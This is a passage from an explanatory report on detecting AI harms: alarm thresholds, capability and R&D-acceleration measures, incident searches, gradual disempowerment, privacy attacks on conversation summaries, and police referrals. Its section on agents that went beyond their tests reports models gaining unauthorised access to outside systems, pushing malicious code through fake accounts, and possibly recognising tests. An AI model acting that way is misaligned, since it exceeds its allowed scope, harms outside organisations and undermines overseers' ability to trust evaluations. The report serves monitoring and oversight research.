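Their second trial used records of 183,000 applicants whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. They defined the harm as being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table shows averages for the betting method over 100 random orderings of the reports.

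| Who complains | Most over-reporting by any group (b) | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy debts | 1.4 | 638 | 16,425 | 1.70 to 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 519 | 9,977 | 1.65 to 1.89 |
| Mostly people with the worst debts | 2.7 | 403 | 4,629 | 1.65 to 1.76 |

The test found groups with a much higher risk even when most complaints came from people who had not suffered the harm. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test at least eleven times slower, and in one of the 100 orderings for the first row it flagged no group within 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which does not weaken their method's guarantee.

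The trial also shows how hard it is to choose b. In each of the three simulations, at least one group over-reported by 40% or more, so an assumed limit of 25% would have been wrong every time. In the last row, the flagged group's true risk was well above average, but the proof guarantees only that a group flagged at β = 1.8 has at least 1.8/2.7, or two thirds, of the average risk.

Even a correct flag would not prove discrimination. For each group, the researchers divided the number of applicants who had healthy debts and were refused by the group's total number of applicants. A group in which a larger share of applicants had healthy debts could therefore score higher even if lenders treated everyone with healthy debts alike.

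Several other assumptions could fail for a chatbot. The basic method treats reports as independent, but a campaign may encourage one community to complain. The method also requires each group's share of users, which may change from month to month and which a company may not know if it does not ask for age or race. If a group makes up 60% of users, its share of reports can be at most 1.67 times its share of users, so a test with β = 2 will never flag it. The method also cannot detect a harm that rises equally for everyone, so a regulator would also need something like the cumulative sum test on the total number of reports.

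Groups can be defined by the product people used as well as by demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find batches with manufacturing faults. A regulator could similarly group chatbot users by model version, and the company would know each version's exact share of use.

### Watching many indicators at once

The three-standard-deviation rule gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks. A regulator that applied it to 100 unrelated indicators every week would make 5,200 checks a year and get about 14 false alarms. If it also tracked each indicator separately in ten regions, it could expect about 140.

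A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but greatly delay detection. To keep the chance of any false alarm on the 100 indicators to 10% a year, the regulator would need a limit of about 4.3 standard deviations. Noticing a rise of one standard deviation would then take about 36 years on average, instead of ten months. Checking each alarm against new data causes less delay. If weeks are independent, the chance that the same unchanged indicator crosses the original limit in two given weeks is about one in 137,000. This works well if the response to the harm can wait a week. But if a detector update raises twenty indicators, all twenty may still be high in the new data and look like separate confirmations of the same problem.

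Failures also cluster by chance. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email and office software, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, and an internal network of the US National Security Agency, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Many people suspected AI, but the government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

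Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about services that have stopped working, provides a base rate for large outages. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the site records slightly more than one a week, where a large outage means over 50,000 US complaints about one company in a day. It recorded four in the week the article describes. If large outages happened independently at an average of 1.1 a week, four or more would fall in the same week about 1.3 times a year, so most years would include at least one such week.

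Two other weeks in the previous year had more than four outages. If outages were independent, there would usually be fewer such weeks. One of the two was Christmas week, so busy periods may strain several services at once. Outages seem to cluster somewhat, which makes a week with four even less unusual.

How alarming the week looked also depended on what people counted. Downdetector received 6.4 million US complaints in seven days, four times as many as usual, but about 3.9 million of them were about Microsoft. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found only three major outages in the 30 days to 16 November, when five is typical. Social media posts were an even worse guide. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that suspected bots produced nearly a third of the conspiratorial ones. Someone who picks the most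 striking week, measure and period after the event can nearly always find something that looks too unlikely to be chance.

The known causes also mostly differ. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not responsible. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update. The aviation agency blamed unstable old equipment, and its initial investigation pointed to two sites, one of which was getting a new router.

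The NSA's case is less clear. The agency said its network failed during routine maintenance. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed urgent fixes for security flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. AI had helped find those flaws. Senator Mark Warner also suspected that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions. AI could therefore have contributed to an outage without writing faulty code or helping an attacker.

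The cluster alone cannot show whether Warner's explanation is right or the outages coincided by chance, and Downdetector's data don't show what causes an outage. The data give some reason to doubt his explanation, because large outages in the US and UK have become less common since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years. But hurried repairs of flaws found by AI are recent, so their effect might not show yet. A fair test would define the measure now, for example as the number of large outages within three days of a security update, and count them over the next six months. It should exclude the November outages, since they suggested the idea.

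### Setting the threshold by its costs

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If p is the chance that a flag is correct, acting on it makes sense when:

p × cost of missing a real case > (1 − p) × cost of acting wrongly

The detector whose flags are right 12% of the time raises 7.4 wrong flags for every correct one. If acting prevents the harm, acting on every flag is worthwhile when missing a real case is more than 7.4 times as bad as acting wrongly. The detector is good enough for showing someone a crisis line number, which does very little harm if they don't need it. It is not good enough for sending police to someone's home, which can do serious harm if the flag is wrong. A company can use the same detector for both purposes but require much stronger evidence for sending police.

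Similar reasoning applies to trends. SAS, which makes statistical software, lists three ways to choose k and h for a cumulative sum test, based on the average time to an alarm, the probability of error, or cost. The cost method needs the most information, but people who use it have to state how they weigh late detection against false alarms. Suppose a real rise of one standard deviation happens about once every 200 weeks. If h is lowered from 5 to 4, the test detects each rise two weeks sooner, which prevents an average of 0.01 weeks of undetected harm per week of monitoring (2/200). It also produces about 0.0038 more false alarms per week (1/168 − 1/465). The lower threshold is therefore better if a false alarm is less bad than about 2.6 weeks of undetected harm.

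If the alarm only leads two analysts to read some transcripts, the lower threshold is clearly right. If it takes a widely used health chatbot offline, the answer is less obvious, because users would lose its good advice along with the bad. Irreversible harm, such as death, justifies a lower threshold than harm that a company can later fix with a refund.

False alarms also cause wider harm. *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how, after the November outages, anxious shoppers bought up essentials and rumours of a general blackout spread online. If officials had then ordered everyone to stop installing security updates, they would have left known flaws open to attackers. Asking each organisation whether a recent update had preceded its outage would have taken little effort, and the answers would have been useful even if the cluster was a coincidence.

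Whoever sets the alarm threshold may not be harmed by both false alarms and missed ones. False alarms take up a company's staff time and lose it business, while its users suffer most of the harm from a missed alarm, so a company left to itself is likely to set the threshold too high. A regulator is likely to set it too low if the public blames it for disasters but never notices the useful products it delayed. Both should publish their thresholds and how serious they assumed each kind of error to be. Patients, for instance, could then object if a company had treated a week of dangerous medical advice as less serious than a day offline.

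## Detecting risks before they have caused harm

An alarm based on reports or complaints can go off only after something has gone wrong. For a disaster that has never happened, such as an AI system helping someone start an epidemic, the count stays at zero until it happens. A count of zero still provides some information, and the amount is calculable.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that every day on which an AI system runs carries the same small probability p of a disaster, and that the days are independent. The chance of n days without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

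(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a million system-days without a disaster, such as a thousand systems running for a thousand days, puts the 95% upper bound at about three disasters per million system-days. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone cannot show that. If 100,000 systems then went into use, disasters at the upper-bound rate would occur 0.3 times a day, or about 110 times a year. Ruling out a rate of one disaster per decade across a fleet of constant size would take thirty years without one.

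Even this assumes that the days are independent, which they are not if the systems share a fault. If the thousand systems are copies of one model, and a flaw would make them all fail on the same day, the record contains only a thousand trials for that kind of disaster, one per day. The upper bound is then 3/1,000 per day, or roughly one disaster a year.

Updates shorten the record further. If the developer replaced the model 60 days ago, the earlier days are evidence about a different system, and the upper bound for a shared fault rises to about 5% a day. The conditions of use also change, because people give a system more tools and attackers learn its weaknesses. Judging a rare risk therefore requires evidence from before the disaster.

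### Milestones that many risks depend on

One way to detect a risk early is to watch for research that would make a particular harm possible. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for deciding which developments to watch. The method starts from an event that would transform society, such as AI manipulating elections on a large scale.

1. Researchers ask experts what stands in the way of the event. They ask machine learning researchers about the limits of their own methods, for example, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. Each obstacle, once overcome, is a milestone.
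2. The experts draw a causal graph, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow progress on B. If they cannot agree, they vote.
3. They pick out milestones with many outgoing arrows, which would unlock many others, and bottlenecks that block the only path to an important milestone. These are the "canaries", named after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

In the election example, people who run online political campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map what a more convincing bot needs. They might choose sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise attitudes and emotions in text, as a canary.

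A second example concerns machines that match an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts to identify three candidates. One was flexible memory, which they expected would let machines learn continually and revise old conclusions. The others were the ability to represent a scene as separate parts that can be recombined, and the ability to reason about things one cannot see, such as another person's intentions.

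Neither example tests the method. The first is hypothetical, and Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph for the second themselves rather than having a group of experts debate it. They acknowledge that only trying the method and tracking its predictions would show how accurate it is. The years since provide a rough check on the first example. Chatbots now hold long and convincing conversations, so clumsy language is no longer much of an obstacle to manipulating voters. A milestone like this can warn that a harm has become possible, but the harm still has to be measured. Lai and colleagues found no reliable baseline for influence operations, so nobody can say how much more effective manipulation has become.

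The method also assumes a delay between the milestone and the event, but Cremer and Whittlestone concede that progress after some milestones could be very rapid. They suggest setting a low bar for what counts as a canary, because monitoring a development that turns out not to matter does less harm than missing one that does. A harder problem to fix is that a good map of what AI still lacks is also a good research plan, so publishing it could bring the event closer.

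### Measuring capability and the pace of research

A more direct approach is to test what models can already do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

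Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole series, which is a little under fourfold a year. The growth rate affects how much time people have to prepare safeguards. If the recent trend continues, models will take nine or ten months to go from 27-hour tasks to tasks of a full working month. At the older rate, they would take about seventeen months.

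The two estimates come from different sets of tasks, so the new tasks may explain some of the difference. METR had to add harder ones because the latest models failed too few of the old ones to show where the models' limits are.

Performance on checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The research group Epoch AI similarly found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results.

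Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that published test scores are reliable warnings, because companies choose when to announce results. A company could privately have a much stronger model than the public knows about, she says in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, a summary of an interview with her. She suggests that each company publish its highest internal score on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not it has released the model.

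She would rather measure what AI does inside the companies, because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to prepare for every other risk. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. But this estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which raises the same problem as Claude's ratings of its own conversations. The trend would be wrong if the ratings became more generous between February and August, and Anthropic would need people to rate a sample of the work to rule that out.

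Cotra suggests a simpler measure, the share of code changes for which AI does most of the writing and most of the reviewing. This is easier to verify than who "led" a project, and it shows where people have stopped checking the code.

### A threshold that may already lie behind

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI's effect on its research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses the threshold when it observes, or expects to observe, its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from more computing power.

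In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR then studied the question with much more access than outsiders usually get. It found that capabilities have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

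That range includes the threshold of 2, so the published estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. Outsiders cannot judge this much better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra, who did not work on either document, thinks the threshold has been crossed, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

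She also shows why a doubling is a late sign. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while training runs keep contributing one, better methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

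progress in methods ∝ √(work × computing power)

With the same computing power, tripling the progress in methods takes nine times as much work. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, but she raises her estimate for today to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. On the same assumptions, making researchers four times as productive would double the progress in methods but raise total progress only from two units to three. Researchers' productivity would therefore give a much earlier warning than the models' capabilities, if anyone could measure it well.

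Nobody has yet measured the speed-up from AI well. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits her estimate, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Randomised trials would be better. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, while a later trial suggested a speed-up but had problems. Because models change every few months, companies would have to repeat such trials on their own staff to keep the results current.

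### Agents that went beyond their tests

Near misses provide evidence about how systems behave as well as what they can do. In 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside the test several times, including in the case of OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. These runs were incidents, and they were also near misses because they could have caused more serious harm.

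Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters, so their rate is easier to measure:

disaster rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that become disasters

The 43 runs put the first factor, for that test, between about 11% and 35%. They do not measure the rate in ordinary use, because the testers had allowed internet access and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. The second factor is much harder to estimate. Anthropic has also found four incidents of its own, which makes 13 cases without a catastrophe. Even if all 13 were independent, the calculation behind the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in five for the second factor.

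People discovered some of these events only because they went looking. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face case, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while preparing records for METR, its staff noticed that the search had left out a set of tests, which contained a fourth case, from January. A configuration error had connected all four tests to the internet.

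Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search works. A method that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because staff knew about these incidents when they designed the search. Staff could learn more by hiding a few dozen invented incidents among the records and counting how many the search finds.

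Finding a risk helps others only if the finder discloses it. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki. OpenAI apparently knew about the takeover many months before the public did.

Tests by a few companies also leave out most agents. AISI surveyed 177,000 tools that let AI agents take actions. According to Matias and Zhang, half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could, for example, browse the web or control a computer. Many were built for finance and business. Such a survey helps measure exposure, although downloads don't show how often people use a tool. Some of these agents run on open-weight models, whose developers have no records to search.

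### Slow loss of human influence

Some risks might never produce a near miss. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, that reason weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. If people lose influence in one area, they could also lose it faster in another, for example if companies that need few workers use their wealth to influence laws. Critch and Russell's story of the automated companies describes a similar process.

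Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for the economy, culture and the state. The last column adds a reason why each group of measures could mislead.

| Area | What to measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of output; the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; spending by AI without supervision | A manager may approve every decision without reading it |
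| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that AI mostly creates; how common and how deep relationships with AI are | Detecting AI-written text is unreliable, and people may choose such content freely |
| State | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policy and security; how well voting still changes outcomes | Laws were growing more complex long before AI |

Familiar statistics do not measure influence either. Suppose a country's output rises from 100 to 200 while total wages rise from 60 to 80. Labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, although workers are better off. They have lost influence if employers and politicians no longer have to take account of what they want, but the national accounts do not measure this.

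Some existing figures come close to what Kulveit and colleagues want. With its 26% figure, Anthropic tried to measure who leads the work in one company. Stanford's study of how people divide work with Claude, and Sharma and colleagues' count of conversations in which users hand over their judgement, do something similar for Anthropic's customers. But all three measure how much people delegate, and delegation is not a loss of influence if people can take the decision back.

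A better test would be for a company or ministry to run one department without AI for a week each year and record what its staff could no longer do or explain. Researchers could also track how often government policy changes after public opinion does. That would come closest to measuring the public's influence, but elections and major laws are so infrequent that a trend might take a decade to show.

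### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Most of these early signs end up in companies' own risk assessments. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

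A conclusion that rests on models' limited capabilities does not hold for long when time horizons double every few months. As models improve, the case will have to rely more on safeguards and training, the parts METR found less convincing. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose an assessment comes out as "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then raises the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. To find out how often a method misses a real problem, a company can train models with hidden faults and see whether assessors who do not know about the faults find them.

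The review relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing from the review. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has, and that METR has close social ties to the industry, which METR acknowledges. METR's criticisms of the report suggest that these ties have not silenced it, but it still lacks independent authority, and outsiders cannot check conclusions that depend on redacted evidence.

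### Whether the warnings will come in time

Optimists can point out that AI's abilities have tended to build on one another, which is why Cremer and Whittlestone think early signs are worth looking for. The incidents of 2026 also fit this view, because they happened while models were still too limited to cause a catastrophe, and they led to changes. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests. Models' weakness at open-ended work may also give people more time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on METR's latest results, was not surprised by that weakness but thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand it.

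The opposing view is that the most important signs may be sudden or hidden. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The second problem has already made one result hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests of this kind, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If awareness is the cause, a longer clean record in tests would not help.

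Cotra and Mowshowitz worry most about speed. Both point out that extrapolating the current acceleration leads to AI that rapidly improves itself, or to superintelligence, within about a year. Neither treats this as certain, and the extrapolation could fail if computing power runs short or if models remain poor at choosing research directions. METR found no such bottleneck, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted part of that evidence too.

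People can also disagree about what the same sign means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that a critic included Claude's 26% share of research in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that it was ordinary business.

A warning helps only if it comes early enough for people to notice it, agree on what it means and respond before the harm occurs. Noticing has been slow. Anthropic took about seven months to find its fourth incident. If its July models had crossed the research threshold, nearly four months passed before METR said publicly that this was plausible, which is about how long time horizons take to double. If the trend continues, models will be able to do a month's work on their own in nine or ten months. A seven-month delay in noticing would leave less than three months to respond.

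## Privacy, surveillance and the cost of errors

Keeping more records of how people use AI, and having more software and people examine them, can reveal danger sooner. But most of these records concern people who have done nothing wrong. They are harmed if private facts leak, if a detector wrongly flags them as criminals, or if someone with access looks them up for personal reasons.

### Private facts in published summaries

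Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, shows researchers descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether these descriptions could still expose an individual. They ran a local copy of the system on real public chats mixed with invented medical chats, which gave a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. An attacker who knew the age, the gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats, and the extracted answers were almost always right (nearly 100% precision). The attack succeeded less often in larger collections, such as 100,000 chats, but remained as precise. The language model that checks descriptions for private details missed major leaks.

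The test involved no real patients, and the researchers reported the problem to Anthropic. The company acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and listed defences it was exploring, such as better filtering and tighter access limits.

The attack depends on planting conversations in the data. In August 2026, Anthropic called this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and then pass automated and human review. Anthropic had also given a privacy lab at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the descriptions it was about to publish. The lab identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

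Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack, because outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance and have a motive to plant conversations. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most practical one.

Random sampling is probably the best defence against this attack. If a study draws one conversation in 2,000, a patient's single conversation has only that chance of being included, and planting more chats does not raise it. The August release was therefore probably safe. But the protection would weaken if studies used much larger samples or followed the same people for months, as research on growing dependence would require.

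### What a mathematical guarantee costs

*Differential privacy* offers a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker plants or already knows. A method M has this property if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible results:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Whatever the method publishes must be almost as likely without your conversation as with it. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, a result can be at most 1.11 times as likely with your conversation as without it when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times when ε is 1, and about 22,000 times when ε is 10. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that your conversation is in the data could raise that estimate to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, but to more than 99% when ε is 10.

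Differentially private methods add random noise. To publish a count, for example, a method can add a random number with a typical size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, the published count will usually be off by about 10. That error hardly matters when counting the roughly 14,400 political conversations in Anthropic's election sample, but it would make a count of the five that broke the rules useless.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private system modelled on Clio. The system uses a noisy algorithm to find the centres of groups of conversations, adds noise to each group's size, and drops the small groups. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations. Kairouz, a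 Google researcher, worked on both this system and the attack on Clio. Google competes with Anthropic, which built Clio, but anyone can check the proof of Urania's privacy guarantee.

The table shows the share of topics in the non-private version's descriptions that the private version also captured. Each total is the sum of the ε values for all steps, including 1 for group sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

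| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Even at the strictest setting, the attacker's suspicion could rise from 1% to 60% in the worst case, although real attackers usually learn much less. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, so for someone with ten conversations about the same illness, ε is effectively ten times as large.

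The remaining descriptions were no worse than the ordinary ones. A language model judged them better in 62% to 70% of comparisons, though it gave both kinds very low scores. Liu and colleagues suspect that their grouping algorithm systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. The algorithm is most likely to leave out rare kinds, which include many of the harms a monitor is looking for.

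Better algorithms may reduce the loss. *SHIP* (2026) already compares five methods with formal guarantees. For now, differential privacy suits statistics about common uses but is a poor tool for finding a handful of criminals. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has applied Urania to real requests for images.

### Catching patterns without keeping records

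Finding criminals may require records that a company promised not to keep. Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic stored none of their requests or the model's replies. Since 9 June 2026, they have had to accept 30 days of storage to use Anthropic's most capable models, unless Anthropic exempts them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as someone trying hundreds of versions of a forbidden prompt. Only a few approved staff can read the stored material, for example after software flags it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter.

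Many businesses refused. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests of the new model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic offered in August 2026. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks or stolen passwords, and sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. A bank can use the models without letting Anthropic's employees read its clients' affairs, and its records are not stored at Anthropic, where a breach could expose them.

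This works well if a criminal has stolen the password of a customer such as a bank, because the bank wants to stop the criminal, but it works badly if the customer is the criminal. Keeping each customer's records separately may also make it harder to spot an attacker who spreads requests across several companies' accounts. Anthropic's software still has to read the data. When Anthropic's scheme and a similar one from OpenAI were announced, neither company had published its detailed criteria for misuse or an independent audit. It was also unclear whether someone suing an AI company could obtain records that its customers hold.

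*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a design in which software sends OpenAI a signal with the type of suspected misuse, but not the content. OpenAI can act on this signal, but its staff cannot check whether the software was right unless the customer shares the conversation. An innocent customer may therefore have to give up some privacy to show that it did nothing wrong. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for people to review because US law requires it to report them.

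Anthropic's compromise does not cover consumers, whose conversations the company already stored. Someone who asks about a miscarriage from a personal account therefore has less protection than a bank that uses the same model to draft contracts.

### When a flag leads to the police

A wrong flag can do lasting damage. In *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill described a father who took pictures of his son's infection. Google's software mistook them for child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

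A missed warning can be far worse. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that software had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that staff had debated whether to go to the police before the company's leaders decided against it. The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

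The case for reporting is that the company knew something the police did not. Banning someone for alarming messages does not make that person less dangerous, and they can easily open another account. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said that any company with a chance to report such a case to the police should do so (Daily Sabah, *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*). British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

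Most flags for something as rare as a planned murder are wrong, and the people wrongly flagged include novelists, angry teenagers and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on. Sending armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis can endanger that person. O'Leary describes referrals as difficult decisions that must balance users' privacy against public safety.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police had already visited the attacker's home several times over her mental health, and had once seized guns there but later returned them to their owner. A report of violent chats might have made the police more cautious about the guns, or might have changed nothing.

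OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred to the police, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the June 2025 account. This is weak evidence that the new rule is better, because any rule can be loosened to cover a known case. To judge the rule, outsiders also need to know how many other people OpenAI refers under it and how many of those turn out to be dangerous. Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine a year of flagged messages (The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). The company could publish the first number from that review, and the police could supply the second.

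Canadian officials and OpenAI also reportedly discussed having Canadian experts decide which flagged conversations should go to the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. Experts without a stake in the company could weigh the two kinds of error more fairly, but more strangers would read the conversations of innocent people.

Fear of being reported can also stop people who need help from speaking up. Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013. Reading these articles was legal, but people apparently no longer felt safe doing it. Someone who expects a police visit may likewise stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, and so miss its advice to call a crisis line. No one has measured how often this happens. Researchers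 could ask users what they would no longer tell a chatbot, before and after a company changes its rules.

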